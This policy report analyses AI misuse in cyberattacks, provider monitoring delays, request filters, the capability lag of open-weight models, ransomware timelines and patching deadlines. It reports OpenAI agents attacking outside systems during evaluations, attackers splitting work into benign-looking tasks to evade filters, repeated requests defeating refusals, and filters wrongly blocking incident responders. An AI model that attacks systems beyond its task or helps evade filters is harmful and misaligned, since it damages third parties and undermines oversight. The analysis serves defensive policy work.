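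The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why government systems missed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

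OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search through old records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The search has led OpenAI to notify over 100 organizations of incidents with its agents. Keeping complete records is therefore not enough for monitoring, because a person or a program must also examine them.

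OpenAI has since begun to monitor its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the state government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case, and it concerns the time taken to warn a victim. OpenAI can also treat any unexpected connection during training as suspicious, which it can't do with customers because they connect models to the internet for many ordinary reasons.

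We can't estimate a typical monitoring delay from these cases, because they include only misuse that somebody caught and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its own examples as the most notable, not typical ones. Providers have more chances to notice misuse that lasts for weeks, so short campaigns may be missing. Accounts that a provider closed within minutes will also be missing, because there is little to report about them. The true average could be longer or shorter than these cases suggest.

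### Blocking requests as they arrive

A filter that blocks requests involves no monitoring delay, so its value depends on how many harmful requests it misses and how much legitimate work it blocks. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have filters that block prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, but they don't give the filters' error rates.

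A hypothetical example shows why both rates matter. Suppose a provider receives a million requests about security, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It then blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

How well a filter works depends on how the attacker asks. Suppose the attacker needs 20 answers and can rephrase each request until it gets through. If the filter recognizes and blocks 95% of the malicious requests, the attacker needs an average of 400 requests, and the 380 blocked ones give the provider plenty of evidence to close the account. But if the attacker divides the work into tasks that look legitimate, as GTG-1002 did, the same filter might block only 1% of them. The attacker would then need about 20 requests and have an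 82% chance of never triggering a block (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

After the Hugging Face test, OpenAI found that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. Codex, its programming agent, also has an optional review system in which another model checks risky actions before Codex takes them. In preliminary experiments, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI examined. These results are encouraging, but they do not measure how often the same safeguards would stop a legitimate penetration tester. The test also used explicit requests for exploits, which are easier to recognize than disguised attacks.

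OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with Codex's standard instructions and tools. This should help prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it protects much less against customers who want the model to attack, because they will give it their own instructions.

Hugging Face encountered wrongful refusals while responding to the attack. Its staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reports. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A filter that cannot distinguish investigators from attackers may therefore slow the response to an attack.

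Providers try to reduce this problem by checking who the customer is. Anthropic uses a verification programme so that approved defenders can still make riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders. Verification gives the provider information that the request lacks, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal approved access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

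Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity from December 2025 to August 2026 on its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strictest safeguards. The attackers it caught used less capable Claude models. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but fewer people had access to Mythos Preview, and investigators might also have missed misuse that got past the filters.

### Models that no provider can watch

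An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can avoid both monitoring and blocking. Companies that host such models can monitor their customers, but nobody has to use a hosted version. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM 5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards.

Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests. Users can remove this training, but often they don't need to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

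Monitoring can cover a new ability only until open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones, catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. In 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulation had no defenders, and AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has fewer tests of this kind.

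Other estimates are similar. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, also a lag of about four months. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI is six to seven months. Lbath and colleagues found that, within months of the first closed systems, open-weight models could also find flaws and prove that they are real without human help.

A four-month lag can still leave a large gap in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. CAISI gave models the patches for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scored how far they got towards a complete exploit for each. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. The closed models ran without their providers' filters. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will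 match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November 2026. GLM 5.3 came out in August, and its success against Firefox in Epoch AI's test suggests that it has closed much of the gap. Its developer, Z.ai, reports that GLM 5.3 solved 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, more than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also reports that the model ranked behind only those two in the company's own comparison on the Chrome flaws.

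Price is unlikely to keep attackers on monitored models. One full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

Criminals and suspected state groups were still using Claude in 2026, even though capable open-weight models were already available. They may have found Claude better or more convenient. As long as closed models keep a lead, cutting off these users can force them to use a weaker model, but each new open-weight release makes that less of a setback.

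## Deciding which cyber harms monitoring can still limit

Closing an attacker's account also prevents less harm when the attacker does damage quickly. A provider that needs ten days to act is too late for the typical ransomware attack, but it can still cut short a spying operation that lasts four months. Fast attacks and models that nobody can withdraw are therefore the main reasons to assess a model's cyber abilities before release.

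### How long attackers go unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days an attacker spends inside a victim's systems before someone detects the intrusion. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 days in 2024 but far below 146 days in 2015. The median was 122 days for espionage and 9 days for ransomware.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of 661 cases from the year to October 2025, gives a median dwell time of three days. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos already monitored, who accounted for more than two thirds of the cases, and five days for customers who called Sophos in to investigate. Dwell time therefore depends on how closely victims watch their systems as well as on what attackers do.

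Detection can come before or after serious damage. When the attacker announces the intrusion with a ransom note, detection and damage happen close together, so Mandiant's median of five days for those ransomware cases is a reasonable estimate of the time to damage. For espionage, the 122 days measure how long theft could continue, but not when it began.

| Harm | From first access to serious damage | Can anyone undo it? | When monitoring could help |
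|---|---|---|---|
| Mass exploitation of a new flaw | hours to weeks, depending on what the attacker does next | often, if the victim finds the intruder before any theft | while the attacker builds the exploit |
| Ransomware | hours in the fastest cases, typically several days | mostly, at a high cost, but stolen data stays stolen | between the break-in and the encryption |
| Long espionage | theft can start early and continue for months | no, but someone can stop further theft | throughout the intrusion |
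| Repeated campaigns by one group | weeks within a campaign, months between campaigns | no, but the next campaign is preventable | after the first campaign |

### Mass exploitation and ransomware

Once an exploit for a new flaw exists, attackers can break into many organizations within hours. If the median patching time is 43 days, the exposure formula implies that 98% of systems are still unpatched after one day. But after breaking in, attackers must do more to cause serious damage. Kutscher reports that in 2025 at least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch, and six more used it afterwards. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the attackers had only installed ways to get back in and looked around. Most of the attackers who used the SharePoint flaw did the same, but one group later deployed ransomware.

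A patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so an organization that patches late also has to search for what attackers left behind. The provider's best chance to help comes earlier, while an attacker is still building the exploit. In the laboratory tests, the best models took between an hour and two days to build one. After that, the exploit can spread to other attackers. At least ten groups used the SAP flaw, so closing one group's account would not have stopped the others.

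Ransomware attackers can steal data and encrypt networks within hours of breaking in. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), they began stealing data 72 minutes after first access, four times as fast as a year earlier. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *A ransomware speed record* describes a case from the security company Barracuda in which attackers encrypted a whole network within three hours.

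Typical attacks take longer. In the Sophos cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to try to reach Active Directory, which controls accounts and permissions in a Windows network. Data theft came about 79 hours after the attack began, and detection followed less than two hours later. A provider would have had to act within about three days to prevent the theft.

Palo Alto Networks attributes the faster attacks to AI, but the fastest cases are a poor guide to the general trend. Quick ransomware attacks also predate today's capable models. According to Security Magazine's *Ransomware dwell time hits low of 24 hours* (2023), attackers deployed ransomware within a day of first access in more than half of the cases that the security company Secureworks handled.

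Often one group breaks in and hands access to a second group, which deploys the ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. If only the first group used a monitored model, banning that group after the hand-off would not stop the second.

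An attacker's preparation can give a model provider more time to notice misuse. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* describes an intruder inside a customer's network who used about a dozen AI agents to write and test code for evading three security products. The agents finished in days what would have taken a human team several weeks. If they ran on a commercial model, its provider had days to notice. But when AI speeds up an attacker's preparation, it also shortens the time anyone has to detect it.

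Most victims of ransomware recover. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations that had suffered an attack, 55% had fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month. These figures probably overstate how quickly victims with encrypted files recover, because they include the 41% of organizations that stopped the attack before encryption. Excluding any ransom, recovery cost a mean of $1.7 million and a median of $375,000.

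Recovery does not bring back stolen data. Attackers both encrypted and stole data in 16% of the attacks in the survey, and Palo Alto Networks found that more of them now steal data without encrypting it. Kutscher adds that ransomware groups increasingly destroy backups and other systems that victims need for recovery.

### Espionage and repeated campaigns

To stay unnoticed, some spies install a program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher reports that such intrusions have lasted nearly 400 days. A late intervention can't undo earlier thefts, but it can still protect documents the spies have not yet taken.

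A provider's records may also help after the intrusion ends. Many organizations keep their own logs for only 90 days, so they can't reconstruct how a spy got in a year earlier. A provider that kept older records of the attacker's model use might be able to tell them how.

Monitoring may help less if the spies rarely need the model. The groups in Mandiant's cases often use tools already in the victim's network and imitate normal administration. A group that uses a model only to prepare its first break-in will have stopped using it months before anyone notices the theft.

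Providers can respond even more slowly when a group runs repeated campaigns. Kutscher describes FIN11, a criminal group that finds a zero-day in widely used business software, steals data from many customers, and sends extortion demands weeks later. Mandiant suspects the group of attacking Cleo's file-transfer software in late 2024 and Oracle's business software in the summer of 2025. A provider that took six weeks to identify such a group after the first campaign would still have had months before the second.

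If a group runs *n* equally harmful campaigns and loses access to the model after the first, the provider averts at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of the total harm, which is half for two campaigns and three quarters for four. It averts that much only if the group cannot replace the model, which is doubtful. Mandiant reports that one criminal group, active since at least 2019, has used at least three brands of ransomware and is probably now using a fourth. Criminals who switch ransomware that often may switch models just as easily.

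### A formula for the harm a ban averts

Suppose harm accrues evenly over a campaign of *T* days, a share *s* of it depends on a monitored model, and the monitoring delay is *D* days. If *D* is shorter than *T*, the share of the harm that the provider averts is

*A* = *s* · (1 − *D*/*T*)

If the delay *D* is at least as long as the campaign *T*, the provider prevents none of the harm. If all the harm depends on the model (*s* = 1), a provider with a ten-day delay prevents 67% of the harm in a 30-day campaign and none in a two-day campaign. If only half of the harm depends on the model, the 67% falls to 33%.

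The next table assumes *s* = 1. Its longest delay, 24 days, is the time OpenAI took to begin containing its agents effectively in the Hugging Face case.

| Length of campaign | *D* = 1 day | *D* = 10 days | *D* = 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 days (median for ransomware that the attacker announces) | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days (median for all intrusions) | 93% | 29% | 0% |
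| 30 days | 97% | 67% | 20% |
| 122 days (median for espionage) | 99% | 92% | 80% |

We can also turn the formula around to find how fast a provider has to be. To avert a share *a* of the harm, it needs a delay of at most

*D* = *T* · (1 − *a*/*s*)

If all of the harm depends on the model (*s* = 1), the provider can avert half of it by stopping the misuse within two and a half days in the five-day ransomware attack, or within 61 days in the espionage case. If only half of the harm depends on the model, the provider can avert half of the total only by stopping the misuse immediately.

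The 29% figure for the median intrusion describes few real cases, because intrusions vary widely in length. In the distribution that Kutscher gives, 41.5% lasted a week or less, and a provider with a ten-day delay would avert none of the harm from those. About 38% lasted more than a month, and the same provider would avert at least two thirds of the harm from those if the intrusions depended entirely on the model.

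### Where the assumptions fail

Harm rarely builds up evenly. If *H*(*D*) is the share of the harm that the attacker has already done by day *D*, the provider averts *s* · (1 − *H*(*D*)). Suppose an attacker does 60% of the damage on the first day of a 30-day campaign and spreads the rest evenly over the other 29 days. A ban after ten days then averts 28% of the damage, compared with 67% if all of it were spread evenly.

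Ransomware does most of its damage at the end of an attack. If the attacker plans to encrypt the files on day nine and needs the model to do it, banning the attacker on day five prevents almost all of the harm. The even-harm formula would put the share prevented at only 44%.

Attackers also keep their finished exploits after they lose access to the model. If an attacker needs the model only for the first two days of a campaign, a ban on day ten prevents no harm, however long the campaign continues.

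An attacker can also switch to another model. Suppose a provider bans the attacker on day ten of a 30-day campaign, and the attacker needs three days to set up an open-weight model that works just as well. If the campaign still has to end on day 30, the ban averts 10% of the harm. If the attacker can finish three days later, it averts almost none. The delay gives organizations more time to patch, but with a median patching time of 43 days, they would patch only about 5% of the remaining systems in three days.

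The formula can also underestimate how much harm monitoring averts, because it assumes that the misuse and the harm start on the same day. Attackers may use a model to prepare before they break in. If they spend five days preparing, a provider with a ten-day delay acts on day five of the attack and averts 83% of the harm in a 30-day campaign.

The share *s* is the hardest number to estimate, because even an attack that used AI throughout may not depend on it completely. An attacker who loses access to the model may be able to do the same work by hand, only more slowly.

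### The argument for assessment before release

Some attackers do most of their damage within hours or days, while the few documented cases suggest that providers often take a week or more to notice misuse. Attackers can keep what the model has already made for them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. For fast attacks, developers therefore need to know what a model can do before they release it, and they need safeguards ready that block misuse immediately. For similar reasons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires tests and safeguards for harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy.

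If an assessment finds a dangerous ability, the developer can still release the model with filters, restrict some functions to verified customers, or give software vendors access first. For an open-weight model, the choice is closer to one between releasing and withholding it, because users can remove the safeguards after release.

A high test score alone does not show how much harm a model would add. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, criticize the common practice of setting a capability threshold and adding safeguards once a model crosses it. Developers who do this can't tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The researchers, led by Murray of the organization SaferAI, instead modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimate yearly damage by multiplying four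 factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attack has five necessary steps, each with a 55% chance of success once the previous ones have worked, so about 5% of attempts succeed. At $400,000 per success, the yearly damage is about $20 million. If AI raises the chance of success at the exploit step from 55% to 90%, the damage rises to about $33 million. If cheaper attacks also double the number of groups, it reaches $66 million. A test of exploit writing can measure the higher chance of success at that step but not the increase in the number of groups.

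Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. The researchers rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the increase nine human experts expected was in places more than ten times what a language model simulating experts predicted.

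The models also assume that attackers have full access to a system's dangerous abilities, so they do not estimate how much harm monitoring would prevent. Combining them with the averted-harm formula would give a first estimate, but that would require values of *s*, *D* and *T* for each scenario.

### Objections and replies

Monitoring can prevent the next campaign, but it does nothing for the first victims, so it should supplement assessment rather than replace it. The 2025 forum post on OpenAI's framework makes a version of the case for relying on monitoring, expecting small-scale misuse to reveal the danger before large-scale misuse begins. FIN11's long gaps between campaigns support that case.

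**Attack statistics have not changed.** Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in a year of cases, a fake video that the target reported at once. Kutscher likewise does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI. These findings weaken any claim that AI has already transformed attacks, but both cover a period before the models that did best in the exploit tests became available. A developer who waits for the statistics to change will learn of the danger only after attacks have caused harm.

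**Attackers breach most victims through old flaws or stolen passwords.** In the cases Sophos studied, attackers exploited flaws a median of 322 days after the vendor's patch or advisory, but that figure comes from only 52 cases, two thirds of which involved the same SonicWall firewall flaw. The broader breakdown of causes is better evidence. Weak or stolen credentials and similar identity problems accounted for 67% of the Sophos cases, and exploited vulnerabilities for 16%. In Mandiant's investigations, however, exploits were the most common way in, at 32%.

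Faster exploit writing would therefore directly affect only about a sixth to a third of intrusions if attackers kept their current methods, but they may change them. In the Sophos survey, the share of ransomware attacks caused by exploited vulnerabilities fell from 32% to 18%, but the company warns that AI could reverse this. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password can also use a model for everything that follows, and the model's provider has no more time to respond than it would after an exploit.

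**Defenders need the same models.** Developers who hold a model back also withhold it from people who could use it to find and repair flaws. Sophos thinks AI-driven discovery and better patching may already explain part of the fall in exploited vulnerabilities. However, Murphy and Stone cite work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A defender who has searched little has probably missed the flaw an attacker finds, but can eventually find every flaw by searching enough.

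Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations will not invest enough to benefit. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, partly addresses this objection, but organizations outside such a programme have to wait. Someone must also assess the model first to know that defenders need a head start.

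**Testing before release misses some risks.** Murray and colleagues agree that tests of abilities are an imperfect substitute for measuring risk. Tests often examine one ability at a time, while an attacker combines several, and the researchers had no suitable test for persuading people to hand over passwords. Testing can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A reassuring result therefore can't justify releasing a model without monitoring, but a worrying one is still useful because the developer can act on it before release.

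### What should change the verdict

On present evidence, developers should assess a model's cyber abilities before releasing it and automatically block misuse where an attack could finish within days. Monitoring is a useful second protection for hosted models, especially against espionage and groups that attack repeatedly. It offers almost no protection once an attacker has a capable open-weight model.

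Monitoring would deserve more weight if:

- providers published delays measured from the start of misuse, and most were under two and a half days, including cases with disguised requests or stolen accounts;
- investigators found that attackers usually abandoned a campaign after a ban, or took weeks to resume it with another model;
- recovered files and conversations showed that attackers needed the model until the end of a campaign, not just to write the exploit;
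- working attacks came no sooner after capable open-weight models had been widely available for a year or more.

Assessment before release would deserve more weight if:

- attackers regularly began exploiting flaws without public exploit code within a day of the fix;
- the typical time from a break-in to encryption or data theft fell from days to hours;
- espionage groups began copying most of what they wanted in the first days of an intrusion;
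- incident responders often found open-weight models on attackers' servers.

If attackers repeatedly used a released model to do what its developer's tests had suggested it could not, test results would deserve less trust. Developers would then have more reason to release models in stages, starting with a small group of verified users, even after a reassuring test.

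## Shortening patching and limiting damage

When a provider can't stop misuse in time, the people who make and run software have to limit the harm. They can release and install patches sooner, give attackers less to study before a patch is available, or build systems that limit what an attacker gains from one successful exploit. Software makers and governments sped up patching in 2026, but the measure with the best evidence, writing software in safer programming languages, takes years to have an effect.

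### Releasing fixes sooner

Google has published more detail than most vendors about how it is speeding up its releases. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) explain in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* that Chrome had issued a main release every four weeks since 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023. The main releases moved to a two-week cycle on 8 September 2026. By then, Google was also testing two security updates a week, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026).

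One reason is the number of fixes. Google reported in July 2026 that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 main releases combined. Language models now draft fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Other AI agents write the tests for those fixes, which Google says can save developers weeks.

The other reason is that Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix before users receive it. If fixes are ready at random times and go into the next update, they wait half the interval between updates on average. That wait is three and a half days with weekly updates and less than two days with twice-weekly updates. Testing adds to both waits. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, an open-weight model needed 12 to 48 hours to build an attack, so twice-weekly updates would leave an attacker little time to use it before the next update.

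Frequent releases are harder for companies that test each one. Google offers them a slower channel called Extended Stable, but *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) recommends the two-week version for most business users because it is more secure. The paper adds that smaller releases make it easier to find the change that caused a problem.

### Patches written by AI

Google's developers review the fixes its models draft, and a test by the password-manager company 1Password suggests that they need to. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to repair each of six recently disclosed flaws, including Copy Fail. The company excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had looked for the official fix. The rest had these results:

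| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves, for example by rejecting valid input | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. When they gave the models only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, the share of clean patches rose to 31%. With wrong information, it fell to 15%. Nearly all the failures in the last row left at least one way to exploit the original flaw, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror*, and fewer than 5% of all patches added a new flaw.

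An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one because it shows attackers where the flaw is without fixing it. More than a third of the patches that did work were fragile because they blocked the attack the model was given but left the dangerous code in place, where a different input might reach it.

Each attempt cost $2 to $3. If both models succeeded at the average rate, a clean patch cost about $8 to $11. But a developer has to check the patches to find the quarter that are clean, and 1Password's figures leave out most of that work.

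The test was deliberately hard, since all six flaws needed changes in several places. 1Password acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have reduced the models' performance. The flyingpenguin blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* attacks the results because, by the research paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. This makes the 26% unreliable, but counting the missed defects would lower the share of clean patches.

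AI patches do much better when they are filtered first. Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that repairs software for selected partners, had to be withdrawn. Linux kernel maintainers accepted every fix that another agent submitted, although it had the easier task of adapting existing fixes to older versions. Neither figure includes the drafts that the systems rejected, and partners can withdraw a faulty fix only if they notice the fault. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running the program as well as reading the code, and to leave the final review to experts.

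### Installing patches without waiting

Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Patches reached half of the machines in 27 days for programs that updated silently, and in 41 days for programs that users updated by hand.

According to the exposure formula, an exploit that arrives on day 63 would threaten 20% of machines with silent updates and 34% with manual updates. If it arrives on day 5, it would threaten 88% and 92%. Automatic updates that take weeks to reach most machines are therefore not enough against fast exploits. One cause of delay is that people put off restarting their browsers, as Android Authority notes. Google is developing Chrome updates that need no restart, according to TweakTown's *Google's AI patched more Chrome bugs in two releases*.

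Organizations also delay updates because a bad one can stop their systems from working. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, software projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to the outside code they rely on, and 3% of the updates broke the build, meaning developers could no longer assemble their program. The 3% figure is only a rough guide to the risk for an organization that installs a finished product, because a broken build does not take a running service offline.

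A hypothetical company must choose between installing an update immediately and testing it for two weeks first. The update has a 3% chance of breaking a program the company needs, at a cost of $20,000, so installing it immediately has an expected cost of $600. Testing would reveal the problem, but attackers could exploit the unpatched flaw in the meantime. For an ordinary flaw, the chance of a break-in during those two weeks might be 0.1%. At $375,000 per break-in, the median recovery cost in the Sophos ransomware survey, waiting has an expected cost of $375, so the company should test first. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 2%, waiting has an expected cost of $7,500, and the company should install the update immediately.

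### CISA's three-day deadline

The US government now sets deadlines in a similar way. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which applies to civilian federal agencies and gives AI as one reason for faster patching. The directive replaces a 2021 order that gave agencies 14 days to fix most newer flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Deadlines now depend on four questions:

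- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers lead to deadlines of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. Tenable says every KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control must be fixed in three days. But MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* and 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, indicate that this deadline applies only if the system is also publicly exposed. The Cisco flaw supports this reading, because its three-day deadline, which ended on 19 September, covered publicly exposed systems. Most other KEV flaws have a 14-day deadline.

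Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet all the deadlines, but CISA has already applied the three-day limit several times. In October it gave agencies three days to deal with flaws in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Ahsay, as Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports.

Three days is far shorter than the measured median patching times for KEV flaws, which range from 13 days after listing (Qualys) to 87 days after disclosure (Moody's). Interpolating the 2025 Qualys curve gives about 78% of cases still open three days after listing and about 55% after 14 days. An organization that patches a constant share of its remaining machines each hour would need to patch half of them in about 22 hours to reach 90% within three days.

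The comparison is harsh because those figures cover all KEV flaws on all kinds of machines, while the three-day limit applies to few cases. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that only 1% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency fell under the three-day limit, and that 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

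The deadline also starts later than it may seem, because CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have begun. It listed the PHP2Shell flaws on 26 October with a deadline of 29 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. The listing came eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first known attempt to exploit the flaws. On 21 October, CISA had already urged everyone to patch immediately, so the binding deadline mainly affected agencies that had not yet patched.

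For the most dangerous cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarizes it, tells them to collect evidence before patching, because data in a computer's memory disappears when it is switched off, and rushing the patch could destroy evidence needed to find an intruder. They should collect the evidence and patch within 24 hours of the listing.

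### Revealing less before the patch

Faster releases shorten the time a fix is public but not yet available to users. A project could remove that time by keeping the fix private until the release, but Lbath and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Open-source projects review and test changes in public, so private fixes would get less scrutiny, and others who build their own copies of the software would have less time to prepare.

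Secrecy would also end at the release, even if the project withheld the source code for longer, because Claude Mythos Preview could build Windows exploits from compiled programs. But secrecy until then would remove the attacker's head start.

Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people who find a bug with a language model to treat it as public rather than embargo it. If it has become common for different people to find the same bug independently, an embargo may keep defenders from learning about a bug that attackers already know.

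We can estimate when open handling would be better by extending the earlier rediscovery formula. During a 90-day embargo, an outsider who finds the flaw on day 60 knows about it for 30 days before the fix. Averaged over all possible dates, including the cases where nobody finds it, the outsider's head start is:

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Average time an outsider knows the flaw during a 90-day embargo |
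|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.6 days |
| 50% | 7 days |
| 95% | 26 days |

If the maintainers announce the flaw at once, attackers know about it for the whole time it takes to deliver a fix. At a 50% rate of rediscovery, open handling therefore reduces exposure only if users can get the fix within about a week. Even this estimate favors open handling, because an announcement reaches every attacker, while the flaw may be rediscovered by only one person who means no harm.

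The Linux kernel's developers can come close to that speed. They fixed Copy Fail nine days after the report, but some distributions still had no patch four weeks later. Open handling would suit the kernel better if distributions could ship fixes as quickly as the developers write them.

A shorter embargo that ends when the fix becomes public would avoid the problem in Dirty Frag, where the embargo began after a fix was already public. Distributions would have to prepare their patches before the change entered the public code. This would be difficult for long repairs like PHP2Shell's.

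### What a head start can achieve

Vendors with early access to a restricted model can find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. A four-month lead gives them about 120 days. If a vendor finds a flaw on the first day and takes 96 to 119 days to fix it, the range of the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians, users have one to 24 days to install the patch before the lead ends. With a median patching time of 43 days, 68% to 98% of systems would still be unpatched at that point.

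A vendor that takes 26 days to fix a flaw leaves 94 days for patching, after which only 22% of systems would still be vulnerable. Chrome has fixed AI-reported flaws at least that fast. Early access is therefore most useful to vendors that can fix flaws and deliver the patches quickly, and Lbath and colleagues advise them to start with their most exposed code.

### Protecting systems that have no patch yet

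Until a patch is installed, a filter can block some attacks. A web application firewall, for example, inspects requests to a website and stops those that look like known attacks. For PHP2Shell, CISA said such a firewall "may provide some protection", according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. Palo Alto Networks warned that its own filter for the October flaw in its firewalls might miss variations of the attack. Language models can easily produce such variations, so filters that match known patterns may work less well against attackers who use these models.

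Closing off access is more reliable where the system allows it. The Palo Alto flaw is in the pages that administrators use to manage a firewall, so only someone who can reach those pages can exploit it. A customer can easily limit access to a few trusted computers. But Cisco's email gateway had a flaw that attackers could exploit by sending an attachment, and customers couldn't close off access because a gateway has to accept mail from strangers. Cisco had no workaround, but it offered the fix as an update to one component, so customers didn't need to upgrade the whole system.

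When nobody can patch a system, the only options left are to isolate it or switch it off. CISA told organizations running unsupported versions of PHP to take those systems offline until they could update. That stops attacks from the internet, but it also stops the service. The June directive gives agencies a reason to accept the loss of service, because a system removed from the internet can move to a later deadline.

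### Making an exploit matter less

Software design can also limit what an attacker gains. Chrome's Site Isolation keeps websites in separate processes, so that malicious code from one site can't easily read data from another. Lbath and colleagues cite 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that this separation would cover. Reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months, though these numbers are small. Adding such separation to existing software takes engineering work for each component.

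Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, which are mistakes that let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Older languages such as C and C++ allow these errors, and attackers often use them to take control. In Android, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. A rise in other flaws would also lower this share, but it is unlikely to explain such a large drop alone.

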